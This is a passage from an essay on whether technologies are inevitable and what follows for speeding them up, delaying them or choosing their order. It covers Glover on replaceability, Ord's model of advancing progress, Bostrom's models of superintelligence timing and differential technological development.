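The best way to resist this conclusion is to argue that speeding up is easier than slowing down, which is sometimes true. Suppose three laboratories work separately and are on course to finish in 2040, 2041 and 2042. The world gets the technology when the first one finishes. With more money, the leading laboratory might finish in 2037, three years early. If it closes instead, the second laboratory finishes in 2041, only one year later than the leader would have. A laboratory that closes can delay the technology by no more than its lead over the next one, and the two that are behind can't delay it at all by closing.

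But the laboratories that are behind cannot easily hasten the technology either. The one due to finish in 2042 would have to finish more than two years early to change the date. All three together could delay the technology by much more than a year if they agreed to or governments forced them to. In practice, laboratories also learn from each other's results, so closing the leading one would probably slow down its rivals. The example therefore supports the claim that no single laboratory can delay a technology for long, but not the claim that nobody can.

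### Why nobody asks for a smaller grant

Bostrom noticed that people apply this kind of reasoning selectively. *Differential technological development* quotes a passage from *Superintelligence* in which he imagines a policymaker who wants to cut funding for a field because of the dangers it might eventually create. He expects scientists to protest that the cut is futile, because someone will develop the technology if it is feasible.

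Bostrom writes that this objection "would seem to cut both ways", yet people almost never raise it against an increase in funding. He imagines protesters who say "Please do not increase our funding. Rather, make some cuts", because researchers in other countries will do the same work anyway and the public should not waste its money. If others would fully replace the work a government cuts, they would also have done the work it funds.

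Others make up for lost effort to varying degrees. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. In November 2004 California voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research, but lawsuits held up the bonds until 2007. California did step in, as the objection would lead us to expect, but it took years. A funding cut can therefore delay research even if others eventually make up for it, and a grant can still speed research up.

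One could defend the double standard by arguing that rivals respond differently to cuts and increases, which is possible, especially in an arms race. If one country cuts its spending, others may fill the gap, but if it spends more, they may feel threatened and spend more as well. Increases would then have a much larger effect than cuts. But a government that accepts this argument has to count its rivals' extra spending among the effects of its own decision, and it might not want them to spend more.

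Bostrom offers two explanations. One is bias, since researchers may be tempted to accept almost any argument for giving them more money. The other is that a country may have a selfish reason to do work that it expects others to do anyway.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same thing if a person or group did not. Jonathan Glover wrote the classic paper on the subject, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't.

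Politicians use this defence too. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* quotes Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, as saying in July 2002 that a change of policy would mean that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply".

Glover was uneasy that the defence would excuse even hired killers and people who run gas chambers, since someone else can always be found to do the work. But he thought the defence was hard to refute, particularly for consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. Butterflies and Wheels holds that even consequentialism cannot justify it. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), Glover's view is that an action that makes no difference isn't wrong, but that actions which seem to make no difference often do.

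To see how large the difference might be, take one of the 37 researchers in the earlier example. If she turned down the job and nobody replaced her, the project would finish about ten days late. Suppose there is a 90% chance that somebody equally good would take her place. The expected effect of her taking the job is then

0.1 × 10 days + 0.9 × 0 days = 1 day.

She brings the date forward by one day on average, and refusing would delay it by the same amount. So if she tells critics that her work hardly matters because others would do it, she can't also tell her friends that it brings the benefits ten days closer.

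If her replacement did only 80% as much work, the project would finish two days late, and her expected effect would rise to 2.8 days (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2). Hiring him also affects the work he leaves. His departure slows a rival laboratory if he was working on the same technology there, and it may delay a vaccine if he was doing vaccine research.

In a large field, one person's effect can be tiny even if nobody replaces her. Among 100,000 equally productive researchers, a year of one person's work moves the date by about five minutes, too little for anyone to notice. Glover tells a story about whether such effects count. In a village, 100 armed bandits each steal a different villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. They feel guilty, so the next week each bandit takes just one bean from each of the 100 plates. No villager can detect the loss of a single bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed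 nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as the week before.

Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, we should count each small contribution as a fraction of the total rather than as zero. He calls this the principle of divisibility. By the same reasoning, a five-minute delay has a proportionate share of the harm or benefit of a longer one. The principle doesn't apply where there is a sharp cut-off, as in an election, where an extra vote for a candidate with a comfortable lead doesn't change who wins. A race between laboratories to finish first also has a sharp cut-off, so a researcher may change the date slightly without changing the winner.

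### What else the chemist changes

Glover mainly replies that the chemist has left out the side effects of his decision. If the chemist turns down the job, he can look for more useful research, which his replacement might never have considered. A refusal on principle may also influence his colleagues, and it leaves him free to campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. He could instead take the job and work as slowly as possible, but Glover warns that someone who practises deceit every day at work may find it hard to keep it out of the rest of his life.

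Some side effects reinforce themselves, in what Glover calls spirals. When people sell a currency, for example, others lose confidence and sell too, so the price keeps falling. If a few respected scientists refuse to work on a weapon, others may find it easier to refuse, and the supply of replacements may shrink. Recruitment can also spiral upwards if each famous recruit attracts more. Glover admits that it is very hard to predict when a spiral will begin or how fast it will go.

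Many people would rather ask the chemist, "What if everyone did that?" Glover follows the philosopher David Lyons in doubting that this helps. If "that" means working on chemical weapons, the results would be bad. But the chemist can describe what he is doing more specifically, as accepting a job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take. If everyone in exactly that position accepted, the results would be much the same as if they all refused.

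So Glover's reply depends on the facts. He describes a chemist who has no influence on other scientists, a large family to support and almost no chance of finding other work. Consequentialists may have to conclude that this chemist should take the job. *Ethics of Chemical Weapons Research* (Schummer, 2018) argues that such research is wrong by both utilitarian standards, which are based on everyone's welfare, and deontological ones, which are based on duties. But a utilitarian could accept this about the research as a whole and still think that one unimportant chemist does no harm by joining it.

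Other critics reject the calculation itself. Alexander Solzhenitsyn said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person refuses to take part in lies even if lies come to rule the world. On this view, what I do matters as well as what happens. Glover suspects that people who follow this principle are sometimes protecting their own virtue at other people's expense. He recalls a story in *The Brothers Karamazov* in which an angel uses an onion to pull a wicked old woman out of a lake of fire. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks and she falls back in.

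Glover also discusses an example from Bernard Williams. A traveller arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. They offer to release nineteen if he shoots one himself. Williams thought it was not obvious that he should, whereas Glover thinks refusing would be a mistake. But even if Glover is right, the traveller's reason to shoot is that he can save nineteen people. If the soldiers had instead invited him to shoot all twenty himself, the deaths would have been just as inevitable, and he would have had no reason to accept.

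### An excuse is not a duty

Bostrom's second explanation of the double standard raises the same issue for countries. Suppose a technology gives a small benefit, B, to the country that develops it, but imposes a larger harm, H, on the world. A government might reason that H will happen whatever it does, because some other country will develop the technology, so it may as well have B. Bostrom parodies this attitude with a scientist who regrets that a device will soon destroy the world but is glad to have won the grant to build it.

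The reasoning depends on how certain the government is that someone else would go ahead. Let p be the probability of that, and suppose that the government cares about the harm to everyone but only about its own country's benefit. If it builds the device, the result is B − H. If it refuses, the expected result is −pH. Building is better only if

B > (1 − p)H.

Suppose the benefit B is 1 and the harm H is 100. If the probability p that someone else will build it is 90%, building gives −99 and refusing gives an expected −90, so the government should refuse. Building is the better choice only if p is above 99%, so when the harm is much larger than the benefit, it isn't enough that someone else will probably do it.

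An impartial observer, who doesn't mind which country gets the benefit, would judge building more strictly. For her, building gives B − H and refusing gives p(B − H). Since H is larger than B, building is worse unless p is exactly 100%, and then the two are equally bad. Governments can also change p. If each builds because it expects the others to, a treaty they trusted could remove that justification for all of them.

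At most, replaceability removes an objection to taking part. Like the principle that "ought" implies "can", it does not create a duty. The chemist with a large family may have a good reason to take the job, but that reason is his family's need for money. A government might believe that its own device would be safer than anyone else's, but that is a separate argument, and it depends on the device being safer.

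Replaceability also excuses only what others would have done at about the same time. If a country builds the device two years before anyone else could have, the world suffers H two years sooner, and the country can't defend those two years by saying that someone else would have built the device anyway.

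## Work out whether earlier is better

Suppose a technology is certain to arrive, and extra effort would bring it in 2040 instead of 2045. The value of that effort depends on whether the future would go better if the technology arrived in 2040. Let W(t) be the total value of the future if the technology arrives in year t. Hastening is good if W falls as t gets later, and bad if W rises. We can't determine which is true just from knowing that the technology will arrive.

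A cure for Alzheimer's disease and a cheap new nerve gas might be equally inevitable, but most people want the cure as soon as possible and the gas as late as possible. The best date can also lie in between. If a drug needs two more years of safety tests, releasing it in two years is better than releasing it now or in twenty years.

Inevitability also limits how much good hastening can do. Bringing forward a cure that is coming anyway gains only the years in between. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord makes the same point about inventions that speed up later progress. If such an invention is inevitable, making it sooner changes only its date. He thinks this was probably true of farming, which people took up independently in at least five parts of the world. The same limit applies to preventing harm. Delaying an inevitable weapon by five years prevents only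 five years of harm, unless the date also affects how people use it.

### Ord's model

Many people think that progress in general has made life better, so more of it sooner must be good. Ord, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), tests this idea with a simple model:

1. Draw a curve of humanity's quality of life, from now until humanity comes to an end. The area under the curve is the total value of the future.
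2. Imagine a burst of progress that puts everything one year ahead of schedule, including science, the economy, culture and moral norms. The whole curve moves one year to the left.
3. Ask whether the end of the curve moves too.

Humanity might end at a fixed time however fast technology progresses, for example when the sun burns out or an asteroid hits the earth. Or the timing might depend on progress. If people will one day invent a weapon so destructive and easy to make that extinction soon follows, then a year's extra progress brings extinction a year sooner.

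Suppose humanity has an absurdly short future of five years, in which quality of life starts at 1 and ends at 10. If humanity had survived, it would have stayed at 10 for another year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 24 |
| One year ahead, fixed end | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 33 |
| One year ahead, end moves too | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | none | 23 |

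If the end date is fixed, people skip a year at quality 1 and get an extra year at quality 10, so the gain is 10 − 1 = 9. If the end also comes a year earlier, they skip the year at quality 1 and get nothing extra, so the loss is 1. Ord compares this second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, since you reach the best songs sooner but hear one fewer song overall.

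The years in the middle cancel out, so the answers would still be 9 and −1 if the future lasted five billion years and the curve rose and fell along the way. But the answers do depend on the present being worth living through. Someone who thinks life today contains more bad than good, perhaps because of the suffering of farm animals, would be glad to skip a year of it even if the end came earlier too.

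They also assume that a longer history of good years is better than a shorter one. The average year that people live through is better in the last row than in the first (5.75 against 4.8), and a few philosophers might prefer the last row for that reason. Ord responds that the value of progress would then depend on a disputed theory about how to compare populations, which advocates of progress also rarely mention.

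### How sure must we be that the end moves?

Let q be the probability that the end moves with progress. The expected value of putting everything a year ahead is

9(1 − q) − q = 9 − 10q.

This is zero when q is 90%, so on these numbers advancing progress has positive expected value as long as the chance that the end moves is below 90%. Someone who thought it 70% likely that humanity would eventually destroy itself through its own inventions should still want the extra year of progress, which would be worth 2 on average.

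Ord gives the same break-even point in a footnote and calls this a promising way to rescue the case for progress, though he also says that the case is "undermined".

One reason is that nobody knows whether 10 is the right number. The break-even probability is 1 minus the ratio of present quality to final quality. It falls to 50% if the last year is twice as good as this one, and rises to 99% if the last year is a hundred times as good. A civilisation that survives until its sun burns out might have been declining for a very long time by then. If its last year is worse than the present, advancing progress does harm even when the end date is fixed.

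The other reason is that the historical evidence covers only the rising part of the curve. Historians can show that people live longer, freer and richer lives than they did three centuries ago, but this can't show what will happen at the end. Ord argues that the usual case for advancing progress is unfinished because it leaves out the question of what will eventually cause human extinction. He insists that he is not arguing that advancing progress is bad.

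*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* argues that a civilisation that survives until an outside event ends it at a fixed date has probably spread across space and governed itself well, so its future probably contains more value than one that ends in self-destruction. The essay concludes that even if the two endings are equally likely, we should act as if the end date is fixed and speed up progress.

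This is partly right. In Ord's model, a fixed-end future doesn't favour speed merely by lasting longer, because the gain depends only on the quality of its final year. But if civilisations survive by settling many star systems, that final year could be worth far more than 10. The essay also concedes that the bet fails if moving ends are much more likely than fixed ones, for example fifteen times as likely when fixed-end futures are ten times as valuable. Ord's numbers lead to the same conclusion, since at those odds q is about 94% and advancing progress has an expected value of about −0.4.

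### When speed changes the risk

So far we have assumed that going faster changes when humanity meets each danger but not its chance of surviving it. Suppose humanity could live for a million years at quality 10, a total of 10 million. A one-in-a-million change in the chance of that future is worth 10, which is more than the 9 gained from a year's progress when the end date is fixed. If hurrying leads engineers to test dangerous inventions a little less carefully, even a tiny extra risk could outweigh the gain.

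Going faster might also reduce the risk. If each year at our present stage carries some danger, such as nuclear war, and later stages are safer, reaching them sooner means fewer dangerous years. Ord notes that skipping a year's risk could make advancing progress good even if every later danger also comes sooner, and in some economic models faster growth lowers the total risk. But if the danger comes from making a discovery rather than from each year spent waiting for it, hurrying brings the same danger sooner.

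These comparisons are so lopsided because the example assumes a very long future. With a thousand good years ahead instead of a million, the extra risk would have to be nearly one in a thousand to cancel a gain of 9. In either case, judging whether faster progress is good requires estimating its effect on the risk of catastrophe, and being certain that progress will continue doesn't help with that estimate.

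### Replies in defence of speed

Ord gives a year in the distant future the same weight as this one, but many economists would give it less. If each year counts for 10% less than the year before, the last row of the table comes out about 0.9 ahead of the first instead of 1 behind, because the improvements come early and the missing year comes at the end.

Economists have good reasons to discount money, since people can invest it and will probably be richer later, but those reasons don't apply to quality of life itself. The only reason left to discount that is pure time preference, which means caring less about a benefit just because it comes later. Ord cites evidence that people choosing on behalf of others hardly mind when the benefits arrive, and he describes a case for progress that relies on impatience as "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". Some philosophers defend giving more weight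 to people who are closer to us in time. The reply works for them, but it relies on a moral premise about whose lives matter most, which many enthusiasts for progress would not want to defend.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* sets the far future aside because nobody can predict it, and bases its case for faster AI on benefits to people now alive. Ignoring the far future removes Ord's loss of 1, but also his gain of 9, which arrives in humanity's final year. The answer then depends on estimates of nearer benefits and risks. The essay's author recognises this, and would accept a one-year delay to AI if it cut the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point.

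Progress could also protect people from natural disasters, for instance by helping them deflect asteroids. Ord doubts that this is worth much, because humanity has survived for about 2,000 centuries, and fossils suggest that the natural risk of extinction is below one in 1,000 per century, or about one in 100,000 per year. Yet in the million-year example, removing even that risk a year sooner would be worth up to 100, so the argument for protection is stronger than it sounds. But the same arithmetic applies to the dangers that progress creates, which Ord thinks are larger. People can also track asteroids without speeding up everything else.

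Finally, progress may be much better than stagnation. Ord accepts that his argument doesn't count against this claim. Five years stuck at quality 1 would total only 5, compared with 24 for the first row of the table. But someone can oppose stopping progress without wanting to speed it up. Some people add that societies become unstable unless their economies grow by 3–5% a year. Ord answers that this would be a reason to speed up growth from 2%, but perhaps not from 5%. And if progress is inevitable, there is no need to speed it up to prevent stagnation.

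### Bostrom's choice of a date

Nick Bostrom, who proposed the completion conjecture, has since tried to calculate a best date for one technology. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who is deciding when to have a risky operation. A better surgeon may become available if the patient waits, but the disease may kill the patient first. Bostrom considers only people now alive and looks for the launch date that gives them the most expected years of life. His basic model has four ingredients:

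- p is the chance that launching superintelligence today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety research reduces that chance.
- m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch. He sets it at 1 in 40, because people now alive have about 40 years left on average.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch. He sets it at 1 in 1,400, roughly the rate for healthy 20-year-olds today.

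His formula implies that people should wait as long as the risk of a launch is above

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19%. The risk takes 9.4 years to fall that far. The table gives some optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
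|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

At a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify a long delay, and if it is very fast, a short wait brings most of the benefit.

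The 9.4-year wait depends on other assumptions too. If a successful launch raised people's remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, rather than 1,400, the formula would give a wait of about 19.5 years. Discounting later years by 3% a year lengthens the wait to 11.3 years, because the extra centuries of life then count for less while the risk of dying at launch counts almost in full. If life after launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. Bostrom finds that discounting favours an earlier launch when the improvement is large enough.

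The answer also depends on whose interests count. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) considers humanity's survival instead of individual lives. By that standard, waiting another year makes sense if it improves the odds of a safe launch by more than the risk that another catastrophe ends humanity in that time. Suppose, for illustration, that this risk is 0.1% a year. If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about 38 years, four times as long as Bostrom's.

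In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, as well as people's consent and most of their actual preferences. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom acknowledges leaving out future generations and writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations". He also warns that a badly designed pause could shift the work to less careful developers, so the date that is best in theory may not be achievable.

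There may also be more than one date to choose. Bostrom distinguishes when developers become able to build superintelligence from when they deploy it. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so in many of his scenarios the best plan is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. Someone who accepts this should want to hasten development but delay deployment.

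Whether or not Bostrom's estimates are right, he addresses the questions that anyone who wants to change a technology's date has to answer:

- Which dates could people realistically bring about, and what side effects would their efforts have?
- How likely is the technology to go well or badly at each date, and how quickly is that changing?
- What do people lose by going without it in the meantime?
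- Whose gains and losses count, and do later ones count for less?

Inevitability rules out never launching superintelligence, but it doesn't make an earlier launch better than a later one. In Bostrom's basic model, never launching is best if the risk is 99% and safety research makes no progress. Under those assumptions, each year of delay adds to people's expected years of life even if someone will eventually launch superintelligence anyway, so anyone who accepted them should try to delay it as long as possible.

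## Compare going faster with choosing what comes first

If Bostrom's completion conjecture is true, people will eventually obtain every important capability as long as research continues. Nobody can then change which capabilities people end up with, but people may still be able to change how quickly they obtain them and in what order.

Going faster brings every item closer. Changing the order can also affect what happens on the way, such as how many people die of a disease before there is a vaccine, and whether anyone reaches the end of the list. A civilisation that learns to make a doomsday weapon before it learns to control one may never invent anything else. Sandberg imagines a history in which people developed space rockets before they discovered radioactivity. Some might have been living on other planets by the time anyone built a nuclear bomb, and a nuclear war on earth would then have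 been much less likely to kill everybody.

So inevitability seems to favour steering, partly because it rules out the main alternative, prevention. People who think a dangerous technology is avoidable can try to make sure it never exists, but if it is bound to come, the most they can do is arrange for it to come in better circumstances. Steering needs a moral premise too, but nearly everybody accepts that we ought to prevent disasters.

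### Bostrom's principle

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom proposed steering which technologies come first. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because the world has many independent powers and little surveillance. A ban can sometimes work well enough even if some people break it. The ozone layer, for example, can recover even if a few factories keep making the chemicals that damage it. But if someone could build a tiny machine that copies itself and destroys the biosphere, a single violation might end humanity.

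He argued that people can influence "the rate of development of various technologies and potentially the sequence". He called his policy differential technological development and especially wanted to speed up technologies that protect people from other technologies. In biology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective equipment and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, it meant having defences in place before many countries could attack. He considered an invention neutral for security if it helps attackers and defenders equally, unless responsible countries make it and so increase their lead.

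In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom added that governments can shape the circumstances in which a technology emerges "by turning funding spigots on or off". *Differential technological development* quotes this passage.

Choosing what comes first can mean hastening a dangerous technology. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come early, before nanotechnology. He thought people would inevitably have to face the dangers of superintelligence, and that it could help them survive nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to help them survive superintelligence. His argument depended on this order, so it gave him no reason to hasten nanotechnology, which he considered just as hard to prevent.

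### The same things, sooner

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2014 that speeding up progress in general matters much less than most people think. He was replying to the common argument that more progress must be very valuable because past progress has improved people's lives and made societies better at solving problems.

Christiano agreed about the past. But growth has to level off eventually because resources are finite, and people in the distant future will live on that plateau whenever their ancestors reached it. He wrote that if someone had magically given the people of 1800 the world of 1900, they would have enjoyed the nineteenth century far more, but later history would have been the same, only a hundred years earlier.

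The dangers would also come sooner. Christiano thought nearly all the ways people could permanently ruin their future depend on technology. Faster progress makes people better at coping with such problems, but it brings the problems forward at almost the same rate. He considered changing the relative speed of different kinds of progress about ten times as important as changing the overall speed.

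Christiano conceded that the usual argument for progress was right for people alive in the next hundred years, and perhaps the next five hundred. So his conclusion depends on caring about people who will live much later. It also depends on most dangers being man-made. One reader objected that the timing of asteroids and super-volcanoes doesn't depend on technological progress, so faster progress would leave civilisation better prepared for them. Christiano answered that natural disasters and visiting aliens together posed a threat of less than 0.01% a year.

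### A danger and its defence

A small example illustrates the difference between speed and steering. Suppose a dangerous technology, such as a way of making a deadly virus at home, will arrive in year 10, and a reliable defence will arrive in year 14. Each year in between has a 2% chance of disaster. The chance of avoiding disaster for all four years is 0.98⁴, or 92.2%, so the chance of at least one disaster is 7.8%.

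| Policy | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Gap | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Year 10 | Year 14 | 4 years | 7.8% |
| Everything comes two years sooner | Year 8 | Year 12 | 4 years | 7.8% |
| Everything happens at twice the pace | Year 5 | Year 7 | 2 years | 4.0% |
| Only the defence comes three years sooner | Year 10 | Year 11 | 1 year | 2.0% |
| Only the danger comes three years later | Year 13 | Year 14 | 1 year | 2.0% |

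Bringing everything forward by two years doesn't reduce the risk, as Christiano would expect. Doubling the pace does, because it halves the time people are exposed to the danger, and this counts in favour of speed. But people would have to quadruple the pace of everything to cut the risk to 2% through speed alone. If they could instead bring just the defence forward by four years, there would be no gap between the danger and the defence.

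The benefit of doubling the pace also depends on what causes the disasters. The table assumes a fixed chance per year. But if the danger comes from laboratory accidents, and twice as much research means twice as many experiments, the yearly chance rises to 4%. The total risk over two years is then 7.8% again.

Some things are also hard to speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably drive very rapid technological development. But it might not speed up parliaments, clinical trials or building sites as much. Suppose the defence takes five years to invent and four to install, so it is ready in year 9, a year before the danger arrives. If research becomes twice as fast but installation does not, the danger arrives in year 5. The defence now takes two and a half years to invent and still four to install, so it is ready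 halfway through year 7. That leaves the world unprotected for a year and a half, with a 3% risk of disaster.

### Comparing the sizes

How much is safety worth compared with a year's progress? In Ord's model, putting everything one year ahead was worth 9 units if the date of humanity's end was fixed. Suppose that a disaster would cost humanity 1,000 years worth 10 units each, a total of 10,000. Reducing the chance of it by a tenth of a percentage point is worth

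0.001 × 10,000 = 10 units,

slightly more than the whole year of progress.

A tenth of a point is small compared with the changes in the table. Bringing the defence forward by three years cuts the risk by almost 5.8 points, which is worth about 576 units. Doubling the pace of everything cuts it by 3.8 points, worth about 380 units, and gives people the technology of year 14 seven years early. Even if each of those seven years is worth another 9 units, the total is about 443 units.

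These results do not depend on a vast future. Cutting the risk by 5.8 points is worth more than a 9-unit advance as long as the disaster would mean a loss of more than about 156 units, or 16 good years. For smaller disasters, going faster can be worth more. If the world would recover from an accident within a year, losing 10 units, moving the defence is worth only about 0.6 units. So the argument for steering is strongest for catastrophes, and someone choosing between faster economic growth and slightly safer ladders could reasonably choose growth.

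The comparison leaves out what each policy costs. Moving all of technology forward by one year means moving thousands of fields, including the defence, so it would normally cost more than moving the defence alone forward by three years. The main exception is a defence that more money would not speed up, for example because nobody has any idea how to build it.

### If the order is fixed too

All of this assumes that people can change when technologies arrive relative to each other. If the defence would arrive four years after the danger whatever anyone did, steering would fail for the same reason as prevention. The historical evidence suggests that the details of technology are less inevitable than its broad direction, but it does not guarantee that people can change the gap between any particular pair of inventions.

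Steering can still work when the danger has to come before the defense, as long as the time between them can be shortened. In every row of the table, the danger comes first. Scientists may not be able to finish a vaccine before they have seen the virus, but governments can build the factories in advance so that people wait three months for doses instead of two years.

An accelerationist could hold that people can change the overall pace of technology but not the relative timing of different technologies. This view is coherent but strange, because hardly anyone can speed up technology in general. A few policies come close, such as better schools, looser immigration rules for scientists and cheaper energy. Governments and investors fund particular projects, and an investor who backs fusion power but would never back nerve gas is already choosing which technologies come first.

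### Can anyone tell which technologies protect people?

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen takes seriously the idea of choosing which technologies come first, but in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) he worries that people cannot agree on which ones are defensive. Some tell him that brain–computer interfaces are obviously defensive because they might help humans keep up with AI, while others think they are obviously dangerous because a company or government might use them to control people.

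A defensive technology can also be a threat. Ronald Reagan's proposed missile defences would have protected Americans, but many analysts feared that a country safe from retaliation would be more willing to strike first. A submarine fleet that can retaliate after a nuclear attack threatens millions of people, but its purpose is to deter attacks. Vaccines seem much more clearly protective, and Nielsen thinks they are on balance, but an army that had vaccinated its own soldiers could more safely use a disease as a weapon.

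Opinions about which technologies reduce risk also change. In 2002, when many people were worrying in public about nanotechnology and few about AI, Bostrom counted building superintelligence as a protective measure. Nielsen suspects that few people in 2024 would have agreed. Bostrom also counted surveillance as protective, whereas Nielsen expects it to increase risk unless people design it very carefully.

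Inventors and officials have often misjudged what new inventions and research would lead to. Sandberg recalls that Hiram Maxim, when asked whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, replied that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how surfaces reflect radar waves. Military censors saw no value in the work and let him publish it, and American engineers used it to design stealth aircraft.

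Waiting for better information can make a technology harder to change. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described this dilemma in 1980: people can change a technology easily when it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, a review of his work by Audley Genus and Andy Stirling, relates this to more recent ideas about responsible innovation. Collingridge advised preferring technologies that people can correct or abandon cheaply if they turn out badly. Steering technology this way requires less foresight, because people only need to judge how hard a mistake would be to undo.

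Careful modelling does not always settle the matter either. In 2015 Nick Beckstead, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate whether getting advanced AI sooner would make human extinction more or less likely. He started from a survey of people at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes, whose median estimate was a 19% chance of extinction by 2100, including 5 percentage points from AI. Beckstead spread the other 14 points evenly over 85 years and assumed that safe AI would end those risks. Getting safe AI a year sooner would then remove about 0.16 percentage points of non-AI risk (14 ÷ 85).

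Beckstead weighed this against the lost year of preparation. If twenty more years of safety research would cut AI risk from 5% to 2.5%, each lost year adds 0.125 percentage points of risk, so hurrying is slightly safer. But if it would cut the risk to 1%, each lost year adds 0.2 points, and hurrying is more dangerous. He called the net effect unclear. He had little confidence in the survey, and he noted that getting AI in 2045 instead of 2050 would not help with a danger that wouldn't appear until 2060.

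These are good reasons for modesty about general-purpose technologies like AI, which affect almost everything, but people can sometimes foresee what a technology will do. Long before anyone built a nuclear bomb, physicists knew it would be far more destructive than an ordinary one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Sandberg thinks it fairly obvious that solar power is good on balance and that a new long-lived poison is not. He expects people to judge best when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to observe its effects. For harder cases, Nielsen recommends that people with different outlooks assess the technology regularly.

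Accelerationists need a forecast too, that coming inventions as a whole will do more good than harm if they arrive sooner. They can point to a good record over the last few centuries, while someone who picks a single unproven defence has no such record. But if nobody can tell whether a particular technology is dangerous, that record is weak evidence that the next ones are safe.

### Technologies that help each other along

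Another difficulty is that the same work often speeds up both the danger and the defence. Research that makes AI models more reliable also makes them more useful, which attracts investment. Nielsen and many others have argued that some AI safety research has probably hastened superintelligence and may have done harm.

Whether such work is worth doing depends on how much it speeds up the defence and how much it speeds up the danger. In the earlier example, suppose a research programme brings the defence forward by three years and the danger by one. The gap shrinks from four years to two, and the risk falls to 4%. If the programme brings the danger forward by four years instead, the gap grows to five years and the risk rises to 9.6%. Deciding on a project therefore requires estimating both effects, even when it is called "safety research" or is known to have some dangerous side effects.

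Brian Tomasik, a researcher who focuses on reducing suffering, finds the same problem in much broader activities. In *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, he wants society to become wiser before it becomes more powerful. Education should help, but it advances technology as well as wisdom. Better forecasting methods would help governments prepare for AI, but they too would indirectly speed up technology. He suggests favouring education that combines science with philosophy, and guesses that progress in social science does more good than progress in engineering.

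Tomasik also noticed that much of the debate about economic growth is beside the point. Richer societies tend to be more peaceful and democratic, but a slow-growing society eventually gets rich too. The debate should be about whether people are wiser at a given level of technology if they reached it quickly or slowly. He compares societies to crystals, which have fewer defects when they grow slowly. He thinks that if people in the Middle Ages had quickly come close to building AI, they would have faced it with much worse institutions than ours. But the comparison could mislead, because long stagnation may make people fight over existing resources, and slower growth leaves more time for a new cold war to start. Tomasik leaves the question open, though he leans towards thinking that faster technological progress in general does harm.

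### Who would choose?

Critics also fear what people would do with the power to choose what comes first, and Bostrom's 2002 paper gives them some grounds. He imagined that one laboratory had just developed advanced nanotechnology, that others would soon follow, and that nobody had a defence. He argued that responsible countries should first try to persuade the rest to accept regulation, but that they would be justified in using force against a nation that still refused, even if it had attacked nobody.

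Bostrom later developed the idea that some future technology might devastate civilisation unless governments had exceptionally strong powers to police it. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* calls this idea a wet blanket over Enlightenment values. Free societies are good at inventing things, so if inventions are very dangerous, freedom can look dangerous too. The founders of e/acc have a more practical complaint, that central planners are worse than markets at finding good uses for technology. Governments can choose badly, as the United States may have done when it hurriedly chose light-water reactors.

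Most steering, however, uses money rather than force and needs much less agreement. Sandberg explains this with the unilateralist's curse, a problem that arises when any one of several groups can act for everybody. Suppose ten laboratories could each release a harmful technology, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, so blocking a danger can require everybody to hold back. Speeding up a defence may need only one willing funder. If ten foundations each have an independent 20% chance of seeing the value of a new vaccine, the chance that at least one pays for it is 89%.

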